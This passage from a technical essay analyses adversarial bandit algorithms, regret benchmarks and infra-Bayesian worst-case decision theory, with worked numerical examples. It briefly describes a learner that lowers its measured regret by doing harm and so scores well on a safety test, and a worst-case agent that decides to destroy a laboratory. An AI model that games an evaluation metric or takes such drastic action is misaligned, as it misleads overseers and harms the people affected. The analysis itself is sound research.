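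The random draw protects the learner from an adversary who knows the algorithm. If the learner were deterministic, the adversary could work out the next pull, put 0 on that arm and 1 on the other, and repeat this for 10,000 rounds. The learner would earn nothing, though always pulling the better arm would have earned at least 5,000. Against Exp3, the adversary can compute the probabilities but not the draw, so it can't lower the reward of the arm pulled without lowering that arm's total, which is part of the benchmark. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) notes that any useful guarantee in this setting requires randomising.

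### What the regret bound is worth

Write *G* for the total reward of the best single arm. Auer and colleagues prove that Exp3's expected regret is at most

(e − 1) · *γG* + *K* ln *K* / *γ*.

More exploration raises the first term and lowers the second. The proof follows the sum of the weights. This sum can grow only about as fast as the learner's own rewards allow, yet it is never less than the best arm's weight, which grows with that arm's estimated reward. The learner's total therefore can't fall far behind. Over *T* rounds *G* is at most *T*, and the best choice of *γ* gives a bound of

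2√(e − 1) · √(*TK* ln *K*) ≈ 2.62 · √(*TK* ln *K*).

For 2 arms and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 309, or 0.03 per round. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) gives a constant of 2 for a version that doesn't require the number of rounds in advance, which lowers the bound to about 235. No algorithm can do better than √(*KT*)/20 on every sequence, which is about 7 here. The upper and lower bounds differ mostly in their constants, and both grow with √*T*, so that growth is unavoidable.

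This shows how much reward caution can forgo in the two-armed case, where the maximin agent always pulls arm 2 for a guaranteed 0.4 a round. Exp3 doesn't know the ranges, but its expected reward over 10,000 rounds is at least 0.37 a round, because arm 2 would have given at least 0.4 on average whatever the learner had done before. If arm 1 gives 0.7 throughout, Exp3's expected reward is at least 0.67 a round, while the maximin agent still gets 0.4. Even under the bait-and-switch that Aryal and colleagues feared, Exp3's expected total is at most 309 below what it would get by always pulling arm 2.

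The case for maximin is stronger over short runs. After 100 rounds the bound is 0.31 a round, so Exp3's guarantee is only 0.09.

The best single arm can also be a poor benchmark. Suppose that over 10,000 rounds, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 in each of the first 5,000 and arm 2 gives a reward of 1 in each of the last 5,000. Either arm alone would total 5,000, so Exp3's bound guarantees only about 4,700 of the 10,000 available. Auer and colleagues give a variant, Exp3.S, that adds a little weight to every arm in each round so that none falls too far behind. If the designer allows the benchmark to switch arms once, the regret bound rises to about 1,760, but the guaranteed reward rises to about 8,240.

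### Doing better when the rewards are random

Exp3 keeps exploring even when no adversary sets the rewards. With the recommended *γ*, it pulls the worse of two arms at least 45 times in 10,000 rounds and 450 times in a million. When rewards are random, the regret of algorithms such as UCB grows only with log *T*, but an adversary can make UCB's regret grow in proportion to *T*. Bubeck and Slivkins (2012) asked in *The best of both worlds* whether one algorithm could have guarantees like UCB's for random rewards and Exp3's for adversarial ones, without knowing which kind it faces.

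The SAO algorithm starts by assuming that the rewards are random. The two-arm version pulls both arms equally often until one looks clearly better, then pulls the other less and less often. If the first phase lasts 1,000 rounds, the chance of pulling the other arm falls to 5% by round 10,000.

After every round, SAO checks whether the rewards seen so far are still consistent with random rewards. One check compares the plain average of an arm's observed rewards with an average that divides each reward by the probability of choosing that arm, as Exp3 does. Under random rewards the two should agree. If the neglected arm improves late in the run, the plain average lags behind because it consists mostly of old rewards. When a check fails, SAO switches permanently to a version of Exp3. SAO's regret is at most of order (*K*/*Δ*) log² *T* · log *K* for random rewards, where *Δ* is the gap between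 the best arm's average reward and the next best, and of order √(*KT*) log^1.5 *T* · log *K* for any rewards. Bubeck and Slivkins call the algorithm a proof of concept, and a practical user would object that one brief disturbance can permanently end the fast learning.

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, removed the need to detect anything. Their algorithm works with losses (1 minus the reward) and estimates them in the same way as Exp3. It differs in how it turns estimated total losses *L*ᵢ into probabilities:

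*p*ᵢ = 4 / (*η*(*L*ᵢ − *x*))².

Here *x* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and *η* = 2/√*t* in round *t*. When rewards are random, a worse arm's total loss exceeds the best arm's by about *Δt*, so its probability is roughly 1/(*Δ*²*t*). With a gap of 0.1, that is about 1% in round 10,000 and 0.01% in round 1,000,000. Each pull of the worse arm loses *Δ* in reward on average, and summing *Δ* · 1/(*Δ*²*t*) over *T* rounds gives (log *T*)/*Δ*.

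The proof uses one argument for both worlds. Take two arms and let *p* be the probability of the worse one in round *t*. Leaving out smaller terms, the regret is at most the sum of *c*√*p*/√*t* for some constant *c*, whatever the rewards. Since *p* is never more than 1, this sum is at most 2*c*√*T*. If the rewards are random, the regret also *equals* the sum of *Δp*. Doubling the upper bound and subtracting the exact expression leaves

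regret ≤ Σ (2*c*√*p*/√*t* − *Δp*) ≤ Σ *c*²/(*Δt*),

because no value of *p* makes the bracket larger than *c*²/(*Δt*). The last sum grows like (log *T*)/*Δ*.

The full bounds, for a version with less noisy estimates, are 2√(*KT*) + 10*K* log *T* + 16 for any rewards, and a longer expression led by (log *T*)/*Δ* for random ones. The second bound needs a single best arm, though Zimmert and Seldin suspect that this is a limitation of the proof. For two arms with a gap of 0.1, the limits on regret are:

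| Rounds | Exp3, any rewards | Tsallis-INF, any rewards | Tsallis-INF, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 309 | 483 | 483 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,087 | 3,121 | 985 |
| 100,000,000 | 30,868 | 28,669 | 1,289 |

At 10,000 rounds, the proven advantage hasn't appeared because the constants in the logarithmic bound are large. But the bounds are only upper limits on regret, and in Zimmert and Seldin's simulations with random losses averaging near 0.5, Tsallis-INF had much lower regret than Exp3 and UCB. Only Thompson sampling did slightly better. This Bayesian method pulls each arm with the probability it currently assigns to that arm being best.

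In another simulation, one arm was always better by the same margin, but the general level of losses moved up and down. Such shifts occur when an arm's reward depends on beating an opponent who is also changing. UCB and Thompson sampling had regret almost proportional to *T*, while Tsallis-INF's regret stayed logarithmic. A Bayesian learner that assumes fixed averages can therefore fail even when the ranking of the arms never changes.

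Tsallis-INF matches the best possible growth rates in both worlds for the basic bandit, so recent work mostly extends both guarantees to harder problems. *Efficient Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Contextual Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2025) describes them as settled for linear bandits, where rewards are a linear function of an arm's features. General methods also exist for problems where the best arm depends on the situation, but they must enumerate exponentially many policies. *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits* (2026) proves both guarantees for agents that learn together by passing messages. *Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret Simultaneously in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) adds a bound that shrinks when the best arm's total loss is small.

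### A limited amount of corruption

Many reward mechanisms are usually random but occasionally adversarial. In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018), Lykouris and colleagues let an adversary change the random rewards. They measure the corruption in each round by the largest change to any arm's reward, and call the total over all rounds *C*. Gupta and colleagues recall in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) that a small *C* is enough to ruin standard algorithms, because it can make them discard the best arm early.

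The usual regret for random rewards is *A*, the sum of (log *T*)/*Δ*ᵢ over the worse arms, where *Δ*ᵢ is the gap of arm *i*. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm has regret of order *A* + *KC*. Tsallis-INF improves this to order *A* + √(*AC*) and does not need *C* as an input. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, Zimmert and Seldin's bound for Tsallis-INF is 985 when *C* is 0. It rises to about 2,000 when *C* is 1,000, which would allow the adversary to reverse the rewards completely in 1,000 rounds. That is still below the bound of 3,121 for arbitrary rewards.

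That figure counts the corrupted rewards as real. If they are false readings and the designer cares about the original rewards, the regret may be higher by up to 2*C*, raising the limit to 4,000. This is still far below the 100,000 in original rewards that the learner would lose by staying on the worse arm throughout. By the same bound, the adversary would need a *C* of more than 45,000 to keep it there.

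Jun and colleagues' attackers did this to other learners with far less total change to the rewards, only partly because the algorithms differ. Their attackers saw which arm the learner had pulled before altering the reward, so they could leave the reward unchanged whenever it pulled the target arm. The corruption bound assumes that the adversary commits to its changes before the learner draws an arm, and *C* includes changes to arms that the learner didn't pull. A designer can rely on the bound if the tampering happens before the agent chooses, for example in a data feed that covers all the arms, but not if someone can intercept each reward on its way back to the agent.

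### Average regret and single runs

Exp3's regret bound holds on average over its random draws. Dividing by small probabilities makes its estimates noisy, and Auer and colleagues calculate that regret in a single run might be of order *T*^(3/4), or about 1,000 in 10,000 rounds. Their variant Exp3.P adds a bonus to the estimates of arms it has seldom tried, which gives a bound that holds with high probability. For two arms and 99% confidence, that bound is about 2,900 in 10,000 rounds, or 0.29 a round. Exp3.P needs a million rounds to lower it to 0.03 a round, while Exp3 guarantees 0.03 on average after 10,000 rounds.

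The bounds for Tsallis-INF also apply only on average, and they limit a weak measure called *pseudo-regret*, the gap between the highest expected reward of any one arm and the learner's expected reward. If a fair coin decides which of two arms gives a reward of 1 in each round, each arm and every learner has an expected total of 5,000 over 10,000 rounds, so the pseudo-regret is zero. But one arm will end with a higher total by chance, and the learner's expected shortfall from that arm is about 40. The difference is harmless here, but it can be large when the adversary reacts to the learner's pulls, because unusually good runs can then cancel out unusually bad ones in the average.

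This weakness comes with having both guarantees. Auer and Chiang, in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016), proved that an algorithm with the best possible pseudo-regret for random rewards can't also have the best possible high-probability bound against an adversary, or the best possible expected hindsight regret against an adversary that reacts to its choices. The loss can be small, though. SAO has high-probability bounds for both random and adversarial rewards, with extra logarithmic factors. For a safety-critical agent, where one bad run matters, such bounds seem more valuable than the fastest learning under good conditions.

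Making a learner robust hurts its performance more when it must test the arms for a while and then name the best one. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2018) show in *Best of both worlds* that pulling arms uniformly at random is the best approach against an adversary, and that any learner robust to adversaries has a higher error rate on some problems with random rewards. A designer who compares several policies in trials and deploys the winner faces this kind of problem.

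### When low regret hides a total loss

Suppose that if a learner pulls arm 1 first, both arms give a reward of 0 in every later round, and if it pulls arm 2 first, both give 1. A learner that starts with arm 1 gets no reward after the first round, but its hindsight regret is zero because the other arm would also have given 0 in each round.

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) traces the problem to the benchmark, which is the best arm's total reward. If the adversary fixes the rewards in advance, this total is what the learner would have earned by pulling that arm throughout. But if the rewards depend on past pulls, it corresponds to an impossible situation in which the adversary reacts to the learner's actual pulls while the learner secretly makes different ones. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also finds no natural interpretation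 for hindsight regret against an adversary that reacts.

An algorithm can lower its hindsight regret by doing harm. If some action reduces every arm's reward to 0 in the next round, a learner that always repeats it has almost no regret, because the other arms' rewards are also 0 from the second round on. This behaviour would score almost perfectly on a safety test that measures only hindsight regret.

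*Policy regret* instead compares the learner's reward with what it would have earned by pulling one arm from the start, with the mechanism reacting to *those* pulls. In the example, always pulling arm 2 would have earned 1 in every round, so the policy regret of a learner that started with arm 1 is almost *T*.

Policy regret and hindsight regret can also differ when the mechanism sets rewards to help the agent. With Ortega and Legg's friendly bandit, an agent that picks arms by coin flip earns 0.30 a round less than one that always pulls arm 2, so its policy regret is 0.30 a round. Its hindsight regret is only 0.10 a round, because the bandit puts the reward behind arm 2 in 60% of rounds when the agent flips coins.

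No bandit algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adversary that reacts. Arora and colleagues' proof uses the trap above. Every algorithm has some arm that it pulls first with a probability *p* above zero. The adversary makes that arm the trap, so pulling it first ruins all later rewards. Over *T* rounds, the algorithm's expected loss is then about *pT*, while always pulling another arm loses nothing. The learner gets no feedback before its first pull, so with two arms it can do no better than flip a coin, which loses about 5,000 on average over 10,000 rounds.

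Exp3 can also fail without a trap. An adversary can copy Exp3's calculations and set each arm's loss equal to the current probability of pulling it. The probabilities then drift towards equality, and with two arms Exp3 loses about 0.5 a round. A learner that always pulled the same arm would lose less and less, because the copied calculations would make that arm less likely. Exp3's ordinary regret bound still holds.

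### Adversaries with short memories

Arora and colleagues recover a guarantee by limiting how many past pulls the mechanism can react to. A mechanism has *memory m* if its rewards depend only on the current pull and the previous *m* pulls. For example, a penalty for switching arms needs a memory of 1.

The learner groups the rounds into batches and repeats a single pull throughout each batch. At the end it gives Exp3 the average loss over the batch as if the batch had been one round. After the first *m* rounds of a batch, the mechanism remembers only pulls of the current arm, so it pays what it would have paid if the learner had always pulled that arm. At most *m* rounds per batch give a misleading reward. Longer batches reduce this error but leave fewer batches to learn from. If *τ* is the batch length and *R*(*n*) is Exp3's regret bound for *n* rounds, the policy regret is at most

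*τ* · *R*(*T*/*τ*) + *mT*/*τ* + *τ*.

With the best batch length, this limit grows as *T*^(2/3), compared with √*T* for ordinary regret. For two arms and a memory of 1, batches of 10 give a limit of about 2,000 in 10,000 rounds, or 0.2 a round. With a memory of 3, the limit is 0.4 a round, and many more rounds are needed to bring it down to a useful level. The algorithm doesn't need to know *m*, but the batches must be longer than *m* for the limit to hold. Arora and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm could lower the limit.

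Assuming that the reward mechanism has a short memory rules out traps, because any mistake soon stops affecting the rewards. Arora and colleagues compare this to the assumption, common elsewhere in reinforcement learning, that the agent can recover quickly from its errors. The short-memory assumption is plausible for switching costs and for opponents who look only at recent behaviour, but it is false for a broken machine or a person who has lost trust in the agent. In those cases the agent needs a source of information other than its own rewards, such as a mentor it can ask before it acts.

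## Learning from partial descriptions of the environment

Exp3 assumes almost nothing about how rewards arise, but its benchmark is no longer meaningful when the environment reacts to the learner. A Bayesian agent can handle such reactions if one of its hypotheses describes them fully, but it may be confidently wrong if all its hypotheses are false. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have been developing since 2020, uses hypotheses that describe only some features of the environment and leave the others open.

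For each action, an ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over outcomes, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of distributions, called a credal set. The hypothesis fixes only what all the distributions in the set have in common. Everything else may change arbitrarily from round to round, and the agent plans as if an adversary controlled it. Such a hypothesis can be true even when the environment is too complex for the agent to describe fully. For example, if every second signal from a machine is 0, an agent can learn and use that fact without knowing anything about the other signals.

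*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of an algorithm that sets a city's traffic lights each day. Residents of one district drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The average number of leisure trips and the average number of trips on the third road are unknown constants, but the split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and the light timings themselves. Each hypothesis specifies the two averages but not the split. To keep total waiting time low in the worst case, the algorithm should use the same timings at both junctions, because if leisure drivers had to wait longer at one, the worst case would be that they all went that way.

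### A benchmark for partial knowledge

Kosoy's formal setting now goes by the name of *robust bandits*. The learner knows a class of hypotheses, and the adversary secretly picks one of them, *h*\*, as the true one. Each round then has three steps:

1. The learner picks an arm *x*.
2. The adversary picks any distribution from the credal set *h*\*(*x*). It may take into account everything that has happened so far, including the learner's latest pick.
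3. The learner sees an outcome *y* drawn from that distribution and receives the reward *r*(*x*, *y*), where *r* is a function it knows.

The benchmark is the maximin value, which for a hypothesis *h* is

*V*(*h*) = max over *x* of min over *P* in *h*(*x*) of E*ₚ*[*r*(*x*, *y*)].

The learner's regret over *T* rounds is *T* · *V*(*h*\*) minus its expected total reward. This compares the learner with an agent that knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do within it.

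This benchmark still makes sense when the mechanism reacts to the learner, because the guarantee holds however it reacts. But like hindsight regret, it doesn't penalize falling into traps. Suppose again that pulling arm 1 first makes both arms give reward 0 forever. A hypothesis must hold after every possible history, so any true hypothesis has to allow both arms to give 0. Its maximin value is then 0, so a learner that pulls arm 1 first has no regret, even though it loses all later reward.

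### Earning more when conditions are good

A learner can earn more than the worst case even when its benchmark is a worst-case one, as the interval bandit shows. Suppose the first hypothesis contains only the two ranges, 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2. Its maximin value is 0.4, from arm 2. If the second hypothesis adds that arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.7 in every round, the maximin value rises to 0.7, from arm 1.

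The first hypothesis claims less than the second, so it is true whenever the second is. Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret on every hypothesis must earn, on average, at least roughly the highest maximin value among the true hypotheses. Here it must earn close to 0.7 a round if the second hypothesis is true, and at least close to 0.4 if only the first is.

A simple rule achieves both over 10,000 rounds. The learner pulls arm 1 until its total reward falls more than 200 below 0.7 times the number of pulls, then switches permanently to arm 2. If the second hypothesis is true, the chance that the total ever falls that far behind is at most exp(−2 · 200²/10,000), or about 0.03%. Switching by mistake adds at most 3,000 to the regret, so the expected regret is at most about 1.

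If only the first hypothesis is true, the learner loses most when the mechanism holds arm 1 at 0.3. The total then falls behind by an average of 0.4 per pull, so the learner abandons arm 1 after about 500 pulls. Each pull loses 0.1 compared with arm 2's guarantee, so the expected regret is about 50, or 0.005 per round. A mechanism that gives higher rewards can keep the learner on arm 1 for longer, but the total loss is smaller.

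An agent that holds only the first hypothesis always pulls arm 2. If arm 2 pays with a chance of 0.4 throughout, the two agents' expected totals are:

| Arm 1's chance of paying | Agent with the first hypothesis only | Learner with both hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 throughout | 4,000 | about 7,000 |
| 0.3 throughout | 4,000 | about 3,950 |
| 0.7 for 5,000 rounds, then 0.3 | 4,000 | about 5,450 |
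| 0.6 throughout | 4,000 | about 4,400 |

The third row shows the bait-and-switch that led Aryal and colleagues to defend an agent that never exploits arm 1, however high its rewards are. That behaviour is right for an agent whose only hypothesis is the pair of ranges, but an agent that reasons about the worst case can have more than one hypothesis. Adding the second hypothesis lets the agent gain up to 3,000 and risks about 50.

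In the last row, the learner abandons a good arm after about 2,000 pulls because it has no hypothesis under which arm 1 reliably yields 0.6. The designer would have to add one to prevent this. The benchmark can also be too easy to meet. If arm 1 yields 0.7 and arm 2 yields 0.8 throughout, the learner stays on arm 1 and has no regret, even though Exp3 would average at least 0.77 a round.

Exp3 is therefore a good alternative for two arms, and it needs no hypotheses. Kosoy accepts that adversarial bandit algorithms are enough when there are few arms. Partial hypotheses are more useful when there are very many arms, as with light timings, which can vary continuously. Adversarial methods can handle infinitely many arms only if the reward depends on the arm in some regular way. This may not hold for light timings, because drivers may abruptly change their habits when a red light passes a certain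 length.

### How fast such a learner can learn

Kosoy's algorithm for larger problems, IUCB, keeps a set of hypotheses that still fit the data. It picks the one with the highest maximin value and pulls that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome can rule out a substantial part of the set. Then it discards the hypotheses that fit badly and picks again. The algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but assumes the worst about everything that hypothesis leaves open. The rule for the interval bandit works the same way, starting with the hypothesis worth 0.7 and falling back on the one worth 0.4.

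Kosoy proves that IUCB's regret grows as √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors, when each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. In the traffic example, one equation sets the average number of beach trips plus cinema trips equal to a constant. The bound also grows with the square of the number of unknown parameters. If the hypotheses are far enough apart, regret grows only with log *T*.

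Inequalities can be much harder to learn than equations. Kosoy studies a family of problems in which, at the limit, each hypothesis restricts the average outcome to one side of a plane. In *D* dimensions, regret on these problems grows at least as fast as *T*^((*D*−3)/(*D*−1)), which is *T*^0.9 when *D* is 21. The interval bandit's hypotheses are also inequalities, so the general theorem doesn't cover it. Its low regret depends on its having only two arms and two hypotheses. If the learner sees only its reward, an equation about the average reward either fixes that average completely or doesn't restrict it at all. This is why the learner in a robust bandit usually observes more than its reward, such as the number of cars on each road.

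Appel and Kosoy reduce the dependence on the number of parameters from its square to the number itself. They also extend the approach to reinforcement learning in which every episode starts afresh. The agent has to learn the uncertainty set by acting in the real environment. Each "arm" is a complete policy for one episode, so the benchmark does count a trap that spoils the rest of an episode. For *S* states, *A* actions, *H* steps per episode and *T* episodes, the regret is at most of order

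*H* · √(*S*³*AT*),

compared with *H*² · (*SAT*²)^(1/3) in earlier work. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, these come to about 0.7 and 3.7 per episode, ignoring constants and logarithms. The maximin benchmark matters here. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust Markov decision processes in which regret against the best choice in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

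Their algorithm shows that the agent can learn from a reasonable amount of experience, but running it may take an unreasonable amount of computation. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a case in which both are manageable. The arms form a ball, and so do the outcomes. The reward is linear in both, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome. Here a learner can achieve √*T* regret, up to logarithmic factors, in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size and the number of rounds. No learner can improve on √*T*, because the setting includes ordinary linear bandits, for which that limit is already known.

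A simpler version of the algorithm shows how it works. The learner pulls one arm for a block of *n* rounds and averages the outcomes, which reduces the noise to about 1/√*n*. It keeps a region of the combinations of arm and average outcome that it currently treats as possible, and picks the arm with the best worst case in that region. The region starts small, so the learner is optimistic. If a block's average falls outside the region, the learner enlarges it just enough to include the new point. The region can grow only a logarithmic number of times. The learner never needs to learn about outcomes that the true hypothesis allows but the adversary never produces. The regret over *T* rounds is of order *n* + *T*/√*n*, which the best block length reduces to *T*^(2/3). For a million rounds that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the full algorithm, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

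Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard. Even the toy traffic problem falls outside the case they solve, because its waiting times are not linear in the light timings. These results therefore don't give designers a robust learner that is both general and fast.

### Putting weights on hypotheses

The learners above keep or discard hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent can also assign prior probabilities to the hypotheses and use them to average the worst-case rewards. In the interval bandit, the rule that tries arm 1 first earns about 3,000 more than always pulling arm 2 in the second hypothesis's worst case, and about 50 less in the first's. The agent will therefore prefer this rule if the second hypothesis has a prior probability above about 1.6%.

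These weights address a common objection, that an agent that plans for the worst case can't function because something terrible might always happen. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 5% to the hypothesis that anything may happen, including a meteor strike that makes every policy worth 0. A policy that would otherwise be worth *v* is then worth 0.95*v*. This doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the agent acts as it would without the meteor hypothesis. The same is true of any hypothesis under which the agent's choices make no difference.

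The complaint is justified for an agent that pools all its hypotheses into one unweighted set, because its worst case is then always the meteor. If saying goodbye to friends would still be worth 0.01 with a meteor on the way, this agent will do nothing else. The weighted agent says goodbye only if it gives up almost no reward by doing so.

Assuming the worst can also lead an agent to take drastic action. An agent might understand almost everything about a physics laboratory except how one particle behaves. If it assumes that the particle will do the worst thing possible, it may decide to blow up the laboratory. Suppose carrying on is worth 1 if the particle is harmless and 0 in the worst case, while destroying the laboratory is worth 0.2 either way. An agent that pools the two possibilities and judges each action by its worst outcome destroys the laboratory, since 0.2 is more than 0. An agent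 that gives the worst case a weight *w* values carrying on at 1 − *w*, so it destroys the laboratory only if *w* is above 0.8.

This reply depends on how much is at stake. If the worst case is −1,000 instead of 0, the agent destroys the laboratory once *w* exceeds 0.08%. An agent that maximises expected value would also act drastically if it gave the same probability to the same disaster. But it would average over everything the particle might do, most of which is presumably harmless, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent scores the hostile hypothesis by its worst member. Designers who want sensible behaviour therefore need to give most of the weight to hypotheses that limit the harm from things the agent doesn't understand.

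### Updating without reversing a plan

A credal set is harder to update than a single distribution. For example, Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Before the draw, a maximin agent prefers a bet that pays 1 on "black or yellow", which has a 2/3 chance of winning, to the same bet on "red or yellow", whose chance of winning could be as low as 1/3.

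Now someone draws a ball and truthfully announces that it is not yellow. The first bet can now win only on black, and the second only on red. The obvious update is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. The chance of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + *q*), which lies between 1/3 and 1. The chance of black becomes *q*/(1/3 + *q*), which lies between 0 and 2/3. The worst case is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent now prefers the second bet.

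Anyone who foresees this reversal can exploit it. Suppose the agent holds the first bet, and a dealer who hears "not yellow" offers to swap it for the second at a price of 0.3. The agent accepts because 1/3 − 0.3 is more than 0. But as a plan made before the draw, accepting this offer guarantees only 0.03, since the urn may hold no yellow balls, while keeping the first bet guarantees 0.67.

Separate updating loses two pieces of information. An urn with no yellow balls was certain to produce the announcement, while an urn with no black balls had a one-third chance of producing it. Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities for each urn to sum to 1, which erases this difference. Separate updating also discards the fact that the bet would have paid on yellow, so that yellow balls made up for any missing black ones.

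The infra-Bayesian update keeps both pieces. In place of each distribution, the agent holds a pair (*m*, *b*), which the theory calls an *affine measure*. Here *m* gives a weight to each outcome, and the weights need not add up to 1, while *b* is a fixed amount of reward. At the start, *m* is an ordinary probability distribution and *b* is 0. When the agent observes an event, it sets the weight of every excluded outcome to 0 and adds to *b* the reward it would have expected from those outcomes:

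new *b* = old *b* + Σ *m*(*y*) · *r*(*y*), summed over the excluded outcomes *y*.

The value of a choice under one pair is Σ *m*(*y*) · *r*(*y*) + *b*, summed over the remaining outcomes, and the agent takes the lowest value over all the pairs. (A final rescaling, the same for every pair, doesn't affect the ranking.)

For the urn, it is enough to look at the two extreme contents:

| Contents | Weight on red | Weight on black | *b*, carried over from yellow | Value of red | Value of black |
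|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No black balls | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| No yellow balls | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In the worst case, red is worth 1/3 and black is worth 2/3, the same as before the draw, so the agent keeps its first bet and refuses the dealer's offer. The agent needs both parts of the pair. If it kept the weights but dropped *b*, black would be worth 0 in the worst case and the preference would still reverse.

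Kosoy and Appel designed the update to satisfy *dynamic consistency*. If two plans differ only in what the agent does after a certain observation, and the agent prefers one beforehand, it must still prefer that one after the observation.

The property has the odd consequence that the agent's choice can depend on what would have happened if the ball had been yellow, even after it learns that the ball isn't yellow. Suppose the agent instead had to choose between bets on red and on black, neither of which pays on yellow. Then *b* is 0 for both contents, red is worth 1/3 and black is worth 0, so after "not yellow" the agent bets on red. In both cases it hears the same announcement and faces the same choice between red and black, but what it picks depends on what the bets would have paid on yellow.

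The excluded branch matters because the guarantee applies to the whole plan. A Bayesian agent can ignore that branch because, with a single distribution, it adds the same amount to both bets. With a credal set, the amount depends on *q*, so the branch affects which contents are the worst. An agent that uses a credal set but ignores the branch will sometimes abandon a plan with a high guarantee for one with a low guarantee, as in the dealer's offer.

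The argument is weaker for an agent that has good reason to trust its later judgement over its earlier one. If it discovers a possibility that none of its hypotheses allowed for, it has little reason to keep to the old plan. People often change their minds in this way, so a dynamically consistent agent may also be a poor model of how human values develop.

### A working agent and Newcomb's problem

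Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. A credal set usually has infinitely many members, but the update is linear, so it maps straight lines to straight lines and creates no new corners. The agent therefore only has to store the corners, just as the two extreme contents were enough in the urn example.

Their first test checked that the agent behaves like a Bayesian when it has only one affine measure, and so no worst case to consider. They gave it and an ordinary Bayesian agent the same grid of hypotheses with equal prior weights, and ran both with the same random numbers on four two-armed bandits. The two agents' regret and choices matched exactly throughout. This is evidence that the code is correct, but it doesn't show that the approach is better.

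They also tested the agent on *Newcomb's problem*. A transparent box holds a reward of 1. An opaque box holds 10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box ("one-boxing"), and nothing if it expected the agent to take both ("two-boxing"). The predictor fills the boxes before the agent chooses, so taking both always yields 1 more than taking only the opaque box. Yet agents that take both usually find the opaque box empty.

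Suppose the agent one-boxes with probability *p*. A predictor with accuracy *α* reads this policy and predicts one-boxing with probability *p*(2*α* − 1) + (1 − *α*). The agent's expected reward is then

10 · [*p*(2*α* − 1) + (1 − *α*)] + (1 − *p*).

The reward changes by 10(2*α* − 1) − 1 per unit increase in *p*. This rate is positive when *α* is above 0.55, so the best policy is always to one-box above that accuracy and always to two-box below it. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns 5.5. The simulated agent switched at this threshold. With the traditional prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold would be 0.5005, just above chance.

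An agent that learns a separate value for each action can learn to two-box in Newcomb's problem even when the predictor is perfect. If it one-boxes half the time, the opaque box is full half the time, so one-boxing earns 5 on average and two-boxing earns 6. The agent then two-boxes more, the box is full less often, and the agent ends up earning 1 a round instead of the 10 it would earn by always one-boxing. Aryal and colleagues cite a proof that such learners can settle only on policies that look best given how the environment responds to them, and these may not earn the most.

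The result shows little about worst-case reasoning, though. The agent knew the prizes, the predictor's accuracy and the formula linking predictions to policies, so it had nothing to learn and no uncertainty set to guard against. Any agent that compared whole policies by that formula would have made the same choices.

The original theory reaches the same answer, but it does use the worst case. With a perfect predictor, the uncertainty set contains two environments, one with the opaque box full and one with it empty. An agent using plain maximin takes both boxes, because that yields at least 1, while one-boxing may yield 0. The theory then adds a rule that the agent receives an unlimited reward if its choice contradicts the prediction. To prevent this, the adversary must choose the environment that matches the agent's policy, so one-boxing yields 10 and two-boxing yields 1. The agent never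 receives the unlimited reward, which serves only to express that the prediction is correct. In this form, the method works only for policies that don't involve chance.

### When the agent doesn't know what people want

An agent needs a reward function to compute *b*, which is a problem if it is supposed to learn what people value. It can treat those values as another unknown feature of the environment. Each hypothesis then limits which reward functions are possible and how people's behaviour relates to them, and the agent takes the worst case over the remaining possibilities.

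People may find such an agent's reward function hard to check, because the numbers that lead to good behaviour depend on the decision rule. For example, people might accept a small risk for a large benefit. A maximin agent that assumes a larger risk may then behave as they wish only if its penalty is milder than the one they would name. Someone reviewing the numbers could therefore reject a reward function that works well, or approve one that makes the agent far too cautious.

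Even if the adversary always chooses the worst values still allowed, the agent can benefit from learning about people's values when its hypotheses make their answers informative. Suppose people want one of two things, and the agent's reward is 1 for providing it and 0 for providing the other. Asking them which they want reduces the reward by 0.1. Without asking, the agent can guarantee an expected reward of only 0.5, by flipping a coin. If the hypotheses imply that people answer truthfully, asking and doing what they say guarantees 0.9, whichever thing they want. If the hypotheses also allow any answer to be false, the best the agent can guarantee after asking is 0.4, so it won't ask.

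## Relying on trusted behaviour to avoid irreversible harm

In the last example, asking people what they wanted raised the guarantee from 0.5 to 0.9, because they knew something the agent couldn't work out alone. Agents need outside knowledge most when their environment contains *traps*, which are states or actions that permanently rule out good outcomes. Crashing a car is a trap because good driving afterwards doesn't make up for it.

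### Why trial and error fails

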